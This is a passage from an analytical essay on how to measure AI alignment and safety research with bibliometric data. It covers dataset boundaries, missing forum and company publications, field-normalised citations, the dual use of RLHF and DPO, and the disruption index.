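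A public tracker released in July 2026 applies a similar method to ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. It classifies 2,328 (4.2%) of the 55,794 papers they accepted from 2019 to 2026 as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, although the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which meets late in the year. The tracker and Silva and Oduro's study give almost the same shares for the years both cover, with 1.5% each in 2023 and 4.2% and 4.0% respectively in 2024. Both used DeepSeek models and similar definitions, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if their methods were independent.

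### Judging the authors' motive

Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020) instead included a paper only if it was directly motivated by the challenge of making transformative AI (TAI) go well and contributed something of substance to that challenge. Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. The database excluded papers that researchers would probably have written without any concern about TAI. Otherwise, it would have had to include every paper on adversarial examples, which researchers mostly study for capabilities or near-term safety. Riedel and Deibel admit that judging motive is subjective.

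Riedel and Deibel aimed for near-complete coverage in their database only of formal research produced between 2016 and 2020 by organisations with an explicit safety focus. They list 17 such organisations. This research made up about 360 items, including work on governance and forecasting. The database also held about 570 other items, such as blog posts and older papers, but its coverage of these was less complete.

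Their rule suits one of their purposes, helping donors assess safety organisations. It is less suitable for measuring progress, because a discovery can advance alignment regardless of why it was made. The rule also gets harder to apply as companies start to want well-behaved models for commercial reasons, since a paper's authors may then have several motives at once.

Papers are easier to classify by the institution that produced them than by the motives behind them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, started with 383 papers from an earlier review and added 1,397 from 35 labs and a number of individual researchers, for a total of 1,780. They acknowledge that this may introduce selection bias. The bias would change over time as more outsiders entered the field. In the conference tracker, 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 had a link to a known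 safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 with retrievable text. A list restricted to papers with such links would show 30-fold growth, while the total number of safety papers grew more than 100-fold.

### Why sizes and trends differ

| Dataset | Boundary | Where the compilers looked | Safety papers | Share of papers searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Trained classifier, broad definition | English-language AI articles, 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | About 2% |
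| Silva and Oduro | Language model, narrow definition | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| Conference tracker | Language model, narrow definition | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Institution and topic | An earlier review, 35 labs and some individuals, to July 2025 | 1,780 | Not applicable |
| Riedel and Deibel | Motive | 17 organisations, 2016–2020 (core items) | About 360 | Not applicable |

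ETO's list is the longest partly because its definition is broad, but mainly because ETO searches far more papers. It covers journals, conferences and preprint servers, where much of the AI research applies existing methods to fields such as medicine. This also helps explain why safety papers make up a smaller share of ETO's AI papers than of the tracker's. The tracker measures how common safety papers are at three selective conferences, and it leaves out preprints, reports and blog posts.

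Silva and Oduro's data show how much the definition affects the trend. Between 2020 and 2025, safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, a 38-fold increase, while ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213. Someone who counted both as safety would find that the same conference papers show an increase from 352 to 2,495, or about sevenfold.

A narrow definition also produces rapid growth because it starts from so few papers. The tracker's 25-fold rise in share begins with nine papers in 2019. If the model had missed three others that year, the rise would be about 19-fold. Some of the growth may come from researchers changing what they study. Under Silva and Oduro's definitions, attacking image classifiers in 2020 counts as reliability research, while attacking language models in 2025 counts as safety research, even if the methods and aims are much the same.

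Newer editions of a dataset can also introduce changes. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* moved the almanac's figures forward to 2019–2024. The new edition lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, or 21% of all safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000. A similar calculation from ETO's figures for China gives a total of about 1.8 million AI articles, so safety's share of AI research is now about 3%.

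The rise from 2% to 3% may not reflect growth, because ETO changed its data between the two estimates. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* explains that it had dropped Web of Science, losing about 7% of publications, and rebuilt its records of authors' institutions. ETO found that the lost publications had little effect on overall totals. But the American share of safety articles fell from 30% in the previous edition to 21%, even though the two editions share five of their six years. The new institution records probably explain most of that fall. ETO also warns that the latest two years may be incomplete, so the end of any trend line is the least reliable part.

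### How the boundary chooses the most-cited papers

Borderline papers affect citation counts much more than they affect the number of papers. Riedel and Deibel found that the top of their citation ranking depended heavily on which papers they counted as safety research. Papers on topics such as autonomous vehicles or the interpretability of neural networks have wider audiences and can dominate the list. Riedel and Deibel suggest reading down from the top and skipping any paper that isn't sufficiently devoted to safety, which requires readers to judge again which papers count.

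Suppose a list has 100 alignment papers averaging 30 citations, and a compiler adds five borderline papers with 1,000 each. The list is only 5% longer, but its average rises to 76, and the new papers probably take the top five places. If the compiler added them to one year's edition but not to the previous one, the field's influence would appear to have more than doubled. A careful analyst would therefore apply the same rule to every year and repeat the calculation with both a narrow and a broad definition of alignment research.

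Using citations to decide which papers count favors well-known papers and the work that cites them. Suppose a compiler starts with some well-known alignment papers and adds every paper that cites at least three of them. This is a quick way to find related work, but the well-known papers will then rank highly partly because other papers had to cite them to get onto the list. The list will also leave out papers that cite few or none of them, including any that start a new approach from scratch.

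## Research published on forums, blogs and lab pages

Citation databases cover web forums, personal blogs and company sites poorly or not at all, and even a perfect rule for recognising alignment research can't find works that are missing from the database.

### Where the work appears

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers from arXiv, the preprint server that most AI researchers use. They also gathered 1,326 items from blogs and personal sites, 372 full-length manuscripts not on arXiv, and several hundred wiki entries and transcripts of talks. A search of arXiv alone would have found about a quarter of the combined Forum posts and arXiv papers. That comparison exaggerates how much research the search would miss, because a Forum post is usually a smaller piece of work than a paper,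 and some posts just announce work published elsewhere.

Kirchner and colleagues used software to map each work by the meaning of its title and abstract, then divided the map into five groups. They acknowledge that the number of groups was partly a subjective choice. Work on the conceptual foundations of alignment, on human values and on governance was mostly on the Forum, while applied work, such as training agents and language models, was mostly on arXiv.

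Researchers have practical reasons to prefer forums. In a comment on *Publish or perish*, a post about making alignment research accessible to academics, someone who had moved from neuroscience to forum writing called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown". Moving a post to arXiv can also be hard. ArXiv's moderators rejected one researcher's post about how a small neural network learns, saying it was a blog post, and rejected it again after the researcher reformatted it as a paper. Another researcher spent perhaps 20 hours writing a post and 89 hours turning it into a paper.

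Since 2022, the balance has probably shifted from forums, blogs and lab pages towards conferences. A public tracker of three machine learning conferences lists 48 safety papers for 2022 and 999 for 2026. Companies and nonprofits both publish at these conferences. Google DeepMind has authors on 107 of the tracker's papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. MATS, a nonprofit programme that trains alignment researchers, led 48.

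Some topics still rarely appear at these conferences. Of the tracker's 2,328 safety papers, 657 are about interpretability, but only 9 are about control (keeping AI systems safe even if they are misaligned) and 5 about model organisms (models deliberately made misaligned for study). These counts are low partly because the tracker gives each paper only one topic, so some control papers may be among the 53 on monitoring. Other papers on these topics may be on arXiv or at workshops. Judging the field by these conferences alone would suggest that almost nobody works on control.

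Company websites are another gap. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared the generative AI research of five companies and six universities. They found that OpenAlex includes most arXiv papers but omits papers published on company websites, and they found no Anthropic papers in it. They searched by institution, so OpenAlex may have held some arXiv papers by Anthropic staff without linking them to the company. After adding papers from the companies' own sites and dividing credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, they credited Anthropic with 62 papers and 8,127 citations. Anthropic averaged 131 citations per paper, while none of the six universities averaged more than 30.

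### Random and selective losses

A database that misses papers at random can still represent the mix of work in a field fairly. Suppose alignment researchers produce 600 applied works and 400 theoretical ones in a year, and a database misses 300 of them. If it misses them at random, it holds about 420 applied works and 280 theoretical ones, so theory's share is still 40%. If all 300 missing works are theoretical, it holds 600 applied works and 100 theoretical ones, and theory's share appears to be only 14%.

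Selective losses also distort trends. Suppose theoretical output doubles the next year and applied output stays the same, so that the field grows by 40%. A database with random losses would also grow by 40%, from 700 works to 980. One that holds only a quarter of the theoretical work would grow by 14%, from 700 to 800. The second database would show the same growth if theorists wrote no more than before but put 100 more of their works on arXiv.

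The effect on citations is larger, because a database can record a citation only if it holds the citing work and can identify the cited one. If 30% of works are missing at random, the database records about 49% of citations (0.7 × 0.7), whatever the type of work. With the selective losses, it records every citation between two applied works but only about 6% of those between two theoretical works (0.25 × 0.25). The theoretical works it does hold will therefore seem neglected, even if other theorists rely on them heavily.

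### Two apparent declines

Riedel and Deibel noticed an unexpected fall in research when they compiled their database in 2020. The safety organisations they followed produced 73 technical papers in traditional formats in 2019, but only 50 in 2020. Across all organisations, the fall was smaller, from 92 to 82. When they included web content such as blog posts, the count rose from 125 to 161. They do not specify whether this count covers all organisations or only the safety ones, but the number of web items more than doubled in either case.

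The number of papers may have fallen because researchers moved to publishing on the web, but Riedel and Deibel call their own selection of blog posts "very haphazard" and doubt that their data provide strong evidence for any explanation. Recent papers also take time to find, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, had stopped publishing its research by default. The pandemic may have contributed too, since most of the fall was in conference papers, although conference papers on governance and strategy increased that year.

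Kirchner and colleagues saw a similar fall after 2019, when the number of alignment papers in their arXiv list dropped sharply even though Forum posts kept increasing. They had built the list by extending a 2020 collection by hand, so they suspected they had missed newer papers. To find them, they trained a classifier to distinguish the 707 alignment papers on the list from 1,679 other papers that those papers cited. They ran it on arXiv's AI section and kept every paper that scored above 75%. With these papers included, alignment research on arXiv grew as fast as it did on the Forum.

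The decline almost certainly came from how the papers were collected, but the size of the corrected rise is less certain. Given one alignment paper and one of the other cited papers, the classifier would score the alignment paper higher only about 75% of the time. It also added 4,621 papers to the original 707. Many of these could be mistakes, and because arXiv's whole AI section was growing quickly, a constant rate of mistakes would also have made the count rise.

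Kirchner and colleagues report that the number of articles on the Alignment Forum rose from fewer than 20 a year in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. But the Forum launched only in 2018, replacing an older site, the Agent Foundations Forum, according to the EA Forum's page *AI Alignment Forum*. Some of the growth may also reflect researchers posting ideas they would previously have shared in private.

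### What each database records

A database can index a web publication as a source, with its own entry and list of references, or record it only as something that other works cite.

| Database | Preprints | Lab pages and forum posts | Citations of works it doesn't index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | In a separate index | Not indexed | Kept as secondary entries |
| Scopus | On authors' profiles | Not indexed | Kept as secondary entries |
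| OpenAlex | Most arXiv papers | Mostly missing | Not kept |
| Semantic Scholar | Indexed | Mostly missing | Not linked |
| Google Scholar | Indexed | Some lab pages, few posts | Some listed as citation-only entries |

Web of Science and Scopus index only selected journals, conference proceedings and books, so neither records the references in a Forum post. An analyst could still search their secondary entries for alignment posts that indexed papers cite, though this would be slow. OpenAlex covers preprints better but doesn't allow this kind of search.

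Semantic Scholar works from PDFs, and an article that exists only as a web page doesn't have one. If the article has no entry, Semantic Scholar can't match citations to it.

Google Scholar has the broadest coverage, but Riedel and Deibel found that forum posts do not collect citations there. Their database included 161 such posts, 106 of them from the Alignment Forum. The tool they used to collect Google Scholar's counts also omitted the citation dates needed to track progress, so they could not work out how many citations a paper had received in each year.

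Web publications would be much easier to track if they had permanent identifiers. ArXiv issues a DOI for each paper, and its record for Latifi Jebelli's *On Transformer Dynamics* (2026), for example, also links to Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar. Web articles can have DOIs too. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an interpretability paper from Anthropic, lists DOIs for several articles it cites from Distill, an online journal known for interactive graphics.

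### One article and its citations

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* in December 2021 on Transformer Circuits Thread, a site where Anthropic's interpretability team posts its research. The article seems never to have appeared on arXiv. It describes the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, as a set of components that read from and write to a shared channel. This description lets researchers work out what each component contributes.

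The article has been influential. A university course on interpretability assigns it as one of three papers for understanding transformers. Neel Nanda calls it an "absolute classic" in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, though he co-wrote the article.

Other papers cite it inconsistently. *Toy Models of Superposition* lists it as a web page. *SemRF* (2026), a paper on the inner workings of language models, lists it twice, once with a web address and once with a volume, issue and page number, as if it were a journal article. A database with no entry for the article would lose both references. One that creates entries from reference lists might record two articles, and one that doesn't check for duplicates would count two citations from a single paper. Citations of *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 article from the same site, also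 vary. *SemRF* gives its source as "Transformer Circuits Thread", and *Prototype Language Models* (2026) gives it as "Transformer Circuits (Anthropic) article".

Papers that reach arXiv late can also be assigned the wrong publication year. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) showed that a method for finding interpretable features in small language models also works on a large commercial one. Anthropic published it on its site in May 2024, but it reached arXiv only in May 2026. A database that uses the arXiv date would treat it as a 2026 paper, and citations from 2024 and 2025 would seem to predate it. Field normalisation would then greatly inflate its score by comparing it with 2026 papers, which would have had little time to collect citations.

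Adding everything on the site to a database would overcount research, because some of it is much less substantial than a paper. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability team shares minor findings that it is "unlikely to ever write a paper about" and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's preliminary thoughts at a lab meeting.

Citation data can miss even a very famous paper when a company also publishes a version on its blog. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data seemed to lack OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had 13,000 citations. They had an earlier version with a different title and no citations. Including the paper would have raised their total of 17,709 citations for OpenAI by 73%.

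### Research that stays inside companies

Databases cannot include research that is never published. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that many companies and universities published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. They cite a report that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons, but they also think the fall probably reflects its shift from pure research towards its Gemini products. Either explanation would reduce the number of papers, so counting papers cannot show which is right.

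Companies may also withhold some kinds of research more than others. The post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tried to answer its title question from public sources. Commenters objected that the companies do not publish most of their capabilities research on language models. One commenter thought that only non-public data could answer the question, and added that many companies are still good about publishing commercially useful safety work.

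If companies publish a larger share of their safety research than of their capabilities research, their papers make them look more focused on safety than they are. Suppose a company completes 90 capabilities projects and 10 safety projects, and publishes 10 of the capabilities projects and 8 of the safety projects. Safety would make up 44% of its published research but only 10% of its actual research. If the company instead published 30 of the capabilities projects, the safety share of its papers would fall to 21% without any change in what its staff worked on.

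A company might find a reliable way to stop reward hacking and use it on every model without ever describing it. That would be progress in alignment research, but it would get no citations. Companies can also publish a result but leave out details. For safety and competitive reasons, Templeton and colleagues did not report the size of the model they studied and left the units off some plots. Omissions like these make a result harder for outsiders to check or build on, but a citation of the paper counts the same.

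### Building a fuller record

Metascientists could add much of the missing public work to the citation graph themselves. They would first save a copy of every relevant post and lab page, with its original date and a permanent identifier. Alignment Forum posts also appear on LessWrong, a larger discussion site, so copies of the same post would need to share one identifier. Software could then extract the bibliography entries and links from each page, and the web addresses from the reference lists of ordinary papers, and match them to the saved works.

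The next step would be to merge each post with any later paper based on it. Strauss and colleagues merged records by title, generally keeping the peer-reviewed version. That rule would work for their own study, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research*, which came out under that title as a preprint in 2025 and a journal article in 2026. Matching by title fails when authors change the title, as OpenAI did with its paper on following instructions. Comparing the authors and the text would catch more of these cases, and posts often link to the paper. Author names are less helpful for early Forum posts because, as Kirchner and colleagues note, some users could not list co-authors until 2019. The merged record should keep the earliest date and count a paper that cites both versions only once.

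Links between posts are easy to collect because the forum software lists them, but deciding which ones to count is harder. One copy of Riedel and Deibel's post lists seven incoming links. One comes from a copy of the same post on another forum, one from a comment under a post that is already on the list, and two from issues of a newsletter that summarises new research. The post has three to seven citations, depending on which of these four are counted. Authors also link for more casual reasons than they cite, for example to define a term or to point readers to their own earlier posts.

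Collecting web pages automatically can introduce errors. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) identified 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, but faulty code had excluded relevant papers from an earlier version of the study. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* noticed that its software had apparently checked only one of the pages where Anthropic lists its posts, and so had missed some safety research. Comparing companies is also risky when the data come from different kinds of page. *Safety blogs*, an analysis of the share of company research devoted to safety, used an index of papers for DeepMind but company blogs for OpenAI and Anthropic, and it advises readers to discount the resulting difference.

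Language models can make this work much faster, but they sometimes invent records. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* gathered more than 3,000 links from preprint servers, forums, blogs and conferences. A commenter whose group was in the review found that the links to the group's three listed outputs were correct but the titles appeared to be made up. The review also listed a critique of the group's work that did not seem to exist. A mistake like that would add a nonexistent work to a citation graph, so a program should check every title against the linked page.

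A fuller record could also create a false rise if it covered recent years more thoroughly than early ones. This is hard to avoid because some old posts have disappeared and authors have edited others. Publishing each trend both with and without web publications would therefore be safer. If the two versions moved in opposite directions, as Riedel and Deibel's counts did in 2020, an analyst would know to check where researchers were publishing before concluding that they had become more or less productive.

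## What citation counts measure

However complete the citation graph is, an analyst still has to turn its arrows into a score. The simplest score is the raw citation count, c, which is the number of arrows pointing to a paper. Raw counts favor older papers, which have had longer to collect citations, and papers in fields where authors write long reference lists. Field normalisation corrects for both by dividing c by μ, the average for the paper's field and year:

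normalised score = c / μ

A small field might have five papers from one year, with 110, 15, 8, 5 and 2 citations. Dividing each count by the average, 28, gives the top paper a score of 3.9. The second paper scores only 0.5, because the top paper pulls the average above all the other counts. *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* (2025) reduces this effect by replacing each count c with ln(1 + c) before averaging and dividing. The top paper then scores 1.9 and the second paper 1.1.

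Percentile ranks avoid averages altogether:

percentile rank = 100 × (papers from the same field and year with fewer citations) / (all papers from that field and year)

The second most cited of five papers has more citations than three of them, so its percentile rank is 60. Evaluators often report what share of a university's papers are among the 10% most cited in their field. This share is useful for comparing universities but not for tracking a whole field, because about 10% of a field's papers are always in its own top 10%.

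The h-index of a set of papers is the largest number h such that h of the papers have at least h citations each. The five papers have an h-index of 4, since four of them have at least 4 citations and the fifth has only 2. People mostly use the h-index to compare researchers. It would be a poor way to track a field, because it almost never falls. If alignment researchers stopped discovering anything, their field's h-index would probably keep growing as people went on citing old papers.

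### One article, two scores

ETO reports that the average AI safety article from 2018 to 2023 had 28 citations, while the average AI article had 16. A safety article with 28 citations therefore scores 1.0 relative to safety research (28/28) and 1.75 relative to AI research (28/16).

Neither number shows that safety is progressing faster than the rest of AI. The 1.0 is set by definition, and the 1.75 shows only that people cite safety articles more often. This might be because the articles are better, the subject is fashionable, or AI research includes many routine applications that few people read.

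The ratio is also unstable. An earlier edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, covered 2017–2022 and gave averages of 33 citations for safety articles and 16 for AI articles, a ratio of 2.1. The ratio probably fell to 1.75 because the newer edition dropped the articles from 2017, which had had years to collect citations, and added an unusually large batch from 2023, which hadn't. ETO's averages pool six years, so a field whose articles are mostly recent will tend to have a lower average. If older articles average 40 citations and recent ones 4, in both safety and AI, and AI has equal numbers of each, its pooled average is 22. If safety has three recent articles for every older one, its average is 13. The ratio would then be 0.59, even though safety articles are cited as often as other AI articles of the same age.

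ETO's newer data, for 2019–2024, include averages by country for safety articles and for all AI articles:

| Country | Citations per safety article | Citations per AI article | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 48.1 | 33.9 | 1.42 |
| China | 35.5 | 22.3 | 1.59 |
| United Kingdom | 37.8 | 34.2 | 1.11 |
| Japan | 26.9 | 13.9 | 1.94 |

Japan has the fewest citations per safety article of the four but the highest ratio, because its other AI articles have so few citations. At Meta and Nvidia the ratio is only about 0.6, which reflects the popularity of those companies' other papers more than it reflects their safety work.

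A small share of articles receives most of the citations. Of the 11,829 safety articles with American authors, 1,643 (14%) are among ETO's "top-cited" articles, the 10% with the most citations in their year. These have about 68% of the citations to the American articles. The rest average about 18 citations each, compared with about 48 for all 11,829.

### The case for counting citations

Citation counts cost little to collect, are mostly public, and combine the decisions of many readers, whereas a handful of reviewers usually decide whether a conference accepts a paper. *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails* (2026) accepts that field-weighted citations can't establish quality, but argues that they provide an internationally comparable record of how much other researchers take up a piece of work. Evaluators can also choose a citation formula before the research begins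 and apply it to every project. Peer review has well-known faults, including disagreement among reviewers and bias against new ideas.

Expert reviewers can disagree widely about the same paper. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent 10% of submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) adjusted that year's scores for how harsh each reviewer was, and estimated that about half of the remaining variation came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. When experts disagree this much with each other, it is unreasonable to expect citation counts to match their judgments perfectly.

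The largest tests come from the Research Excellence Framework, a UK exercise in which expert panels grade universities' research from one to four stars. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (2022) compared the panels' grades with field-normalised citations for 87,739 journal articles in 34 fields. The correlation was positive in every field but ranged from very weak (0.1) to strong (0.5). No field had a citation level above which every article was excellent.

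Citation counts agree with peer review more closely for groups of papers than for single papers. Traag and Waltman (2018), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review*, explain that an official report on the 2014 exercise found correlations of only about 0.2–0.4 because it compared individual publications. Most earlier studies had compared whole departments and found correlations of about 0.6–0.7, and one found about 0.9 in psychology. In physics, clinical medicine and public health, Traag and Waltman found that citations agreed with the panels about as well as the panels could be expected to agree with themselves. Other researchers found that departments' h-indices did not predict the 2014 results well enough to be useful.

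These results are encouraging for measuring a whole field, since a field is a very large group of papers, but some of the high correlations come from size. Traag and Waltman describe research on seven fields in which the correlation between average citations and average grades ranged from 0.34 in history and engineering to about 0.6 in biology and chemistry. With totals instead of averages, the correlation rose to about 0.9 in every field, because large departments have more citations and more good papers. Total citations to alignment research would likewise rise with the number of researchers, even if the typical paper did not improve.

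Normalisation does not always help. According to *Do altmetric scores reflect article quality?* (2022), normalised counts tracked the 2014 panels' grades better than raw counts in only 12 of 36 fields, presumably because the database sorted articles into fields badly. Alignment has no agreed category, so the problem could be worse there.

These studies compare articles or departments within a single assessment. They show that better papers tend to have more citations than their contemporaries, which supports using citations for ranking, but they don't show that a field's citations rise when its research improves. Expert grades may not be able to settle that, because a panel's idea of excellent work could change from one decade to the next. *Like-for-like bibliometric substitutes for peer review* (2019) points out that "world leading" is a subjective standard with no external reference.

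### Weaker agreement in machine learning

Alignment researchers increasingly publish at machine learning conferences, where reviewers' scores and citations correlate only weakly. Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, found a correlation of 0.19 across 15,002 accepted papers with public reviews. It was about 0.15 at ICLR and about 0.1 or less at NeurIPS. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* found no significant correlation between quality scores and citations after seven years for the 414 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews correlated more strongly with citations (0.25) than their quality scores did (0.05). One possible reason is that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also attracts citations. The most-cited paper that the conference rejected had more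 citations than all but two of the papers it accepted.

Review scores correlate more strongly with citations when researchers include rejected papers, but some of the increase may come from acceptance itself, which brings publicity and therefore citations. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.46 for all ICLR 2020 submissions, but only 0.17 among accepted posters and 0.22 among rejected or withdrawn papers. However, accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a correlation is harder to find when the scores barely vary.

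Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, found a much higher correlation of 0.57 for ICLR 2025, and 0.43 among accepted papers alone. This is the best recent evidence that citations are a guide to quality in machine learning. But it rests on 126 papers, all with at least one citation, from a sample they chose to span the whole range of scores. I would put more weight on the larger studies. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for alignment papers alone.

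### Why authors cite

Anyone who evaluates research by citations assumes that authors cite a work because it contributed something to their own. *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (Bornmann and Leibel, 2025) traces this assumption to Merton's view of citation as a way of giving credit, and reviews the evidence that authors often have other reasons. When someone writing about reward hacking cites an earlier paper, its count rises by one whether they used its method, wanted a famous name to make their own claim more persuasive, thought the paper was wrong, or mentioned it because papers on reward hacking usually do so in the introduction.

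The less substantial reasons for citing are common. Across the studies Bornmann and Leibel review, up to 50% of citations were perfunctory and up to 40% were mainly meant to persuade. They also describe a survey in which Teplitskiy and colleagues asked 9,380 authors about 17,154 of their citations. Respondents said that 54% of the cited works had little or no influence on them. Most studies also find errors in 10–20% of citations.

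Riedel and Deibel ranked safety papers by citations, but they warn that citations are at best "a measure of the amount of discussion about a paper", and that the most discussed topics on Twitter are not the most important ones. Given the survey results, even this may overstate what citations measure, since many citations only name a paper in a list.

Careless citing does not necessarily distort a trend in citation counts. Bornmann and Leibel distinguish noise, which is unwanted scatter in what authors choose to cite, from bias, which is a systematic tilt. Noise mostly averages out over thousands of papers. If half of all citations reflected no real influence every year, the count would be twice as high as it should be, but it would still rise and fall with real influence. A change in citing habits, however, can create a false trend. If 100 citations a year reflect real influence, and the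 share of empty citations grows from 50% to 60%, the total rises from 200 to 250, and the field appears 25% more influential when its real influence has not changed. Language models that suggest references could easily have an effect of this size.

Citation bias can make a field look more successful than it is. Medical researchers prefer to cite studies with statistically significant results, so treatments can seem more effective than they are. If alignment researchers cite failed attempts to reproduce methods less often than they cite methods that appear to work, the citation record will be too optimistic in the same way.

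Reasons for citing differ between disciplines. Linguists tend to cite work that supports their own, while philosophers more often cite work to dispute it. Alignment research includes both philosophical argument and engineering, and as the mix shifts towards engineering, the usual reasons for citing a paper may change.

### Popularity and growth

Papers with many citations attract more because people are more likely to come across them. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect. For example, two equally good papers on the same problem might, by luck, have 10 and 5 citations after a year. If later authors choose between them in proportion to their existing citations, then after another 300 citations the expected totals are 210 and 105, and the lead has grown from 5 to 105. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of peer review, adjusts a paper's citation percentile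 for how widely cited its authors already were, to try to correct for this effect.

Citation counts rise across a field as it grows, because there are more new papers to cite the earlier ones. *A two-stage model for factors influencing citation counts* (2025) notes that articles in fast-growing research areas usually get more citations than the average for their field. The public tracker of three machine learning conferences counted 101 safety papers for 2023 and 370 for 2024. If every 2024 paper cited ten of the 2023 papers, the 2023 papers would average about 37 citations each. If the field had stayed at 101 papers, they would have averaged 10, so the extra 27 citations per paper would come entirely from hiring and funding.

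Dividing each paper's citations by the number of later papers that might have cited it removes the inflation. But the average score then depends only on how many references papers include and how many earlier papers they can cite. In the example it would be 10/101, or about 0.1, whether the 2023 papers had solved half of alignment or none of it. The correction is fine for comparing papers with each other, but it can't show whether the field has advanced.

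### When an alignment method becomes a product tool

Citations to alignment research are also harder to interpret because some of its best-known methods turned out to be very useful for building products. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presented this as a way to align models with their users, noting that larger models were not necessarily better at following a user's intent. This is the OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations that Strauss and colleagues found missing from their data.

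Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is now standard in the industry. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, calls it a cornerstone of post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw language model into a usable one. A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on the same kind of comparisons between answers without a separate model to score them.

Papers that cite DPO use it for very different things. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes it as a tool for safety, where the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected one contains harmful content. *De Novo Molecular Design Enabled by Direct Preference Optimization and Curriculum Learning* (2025) uses it to design molecules, and *FestDPO* (2026) uses it to improve image generators. *Steering Generative Models for Protein Design* (2025) cites it in a survey of protein design, along with work that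 used it to make proteins less visible to the immune system. All of these papers use the word "alignment", but in the last three it means getting a generator to produce outputs with the desired properties.

Other papers cite RLHF to criticise it. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) argues that it is not a suitable method for making AI safe or ethical, while accepting that it has improved language models' performance. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT, but argues that such safety training only makes refusals more likely and leaves harmful abilities in place. These examples show the range of uses but not how common each is. Nobody seems to have sorted a representative sample of citations to RLHF or DPO by purpose.

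Alignment researchers disagree about whether the popularity of RLHF is good news. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, defends the early work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argues that it is hard to work on the more difficult alignment problems before basic solutions are in use, and that most fields progress by solving real problems one at a time. On this view, wide adoption is a success. A commenter on the post replied that ChatGPT owed most of its success to RLHF, and guessed that by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft it had advanced capabilities as much as $10 billion of investment would have. *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* makes a similar argument about practical alignment methods in general.

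How much harm or good RLHF did depends on what would have happened without it. If companies would soon have invented it anyway, alignment researchers did little to speed up AI, but they also deserve little credit for making models more obedient. Citations can't help answer this question, because they only record what people used.

A citation count doesn't show whether a method improves safety relative to capabilities, which is the more useful test that *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes. A method that raises both together may leave the balance between them unchanged. *Safetywashing* (2024) adds that companies can present advances in capabilities as progress on safety by reporting safety scores that rise with capabilities anyway. It recommends reporting how closely scores on new safety tests track capabilities.

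Citations from capabilities research show that a method is useful, but on their own they are neither a success nor a failure for alignment. For RLHF, that usefulness includes making today's models better at following instructions. But a chemist who used DPO to design better molecules would cite it whether or not it made language models more honest, so the citation is almost no evidence about honesty. It is even weaker evidence about overseeing systems more capable than people, where human comparisons of a model's answers may stop being reliable.

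Sorting the citations by use would make them more informative. A researcher could draw 200 citing papers at random from each year, read the passages that mention the method, and record whether the authors used it for safety, used it for something else, criticised it or only mentioned it. If 30% used it for safety, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. Total citations might triple from 1,000 to 3,000 while the safety share falls from 30% to 10%, leaving 300 safety uses in both years.

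## The disruption index

A citation count gives every citing paper equal weight, but a paper's disruption index also depends on whether the papers that cite it also cite the work it built on. If they do, the paper has presumably added to that work instead of displacing it.

Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced the index in 2017 to measure how much new patents shift technology. *In search of innovative potential* (2024) recounts that Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans adapted it to research papers in 2019 to study how a team's size affects whether its work is disruptive. Many metascientists call it the CD index, for consolidation and disruption.

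### Sorting the later papers

An analyst starts by collecting every later paper that cites the focal paper, any of its references, or both. These papers fall into three groups:

- Ni is the number that cite the focal paper but none of its references.
- Nj is the number that cite the focal paper and at least one of its references.
- Nk is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the focal paper.

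The index is then:

D = (Ni − Nj) / (Ni + Nj + Nk)
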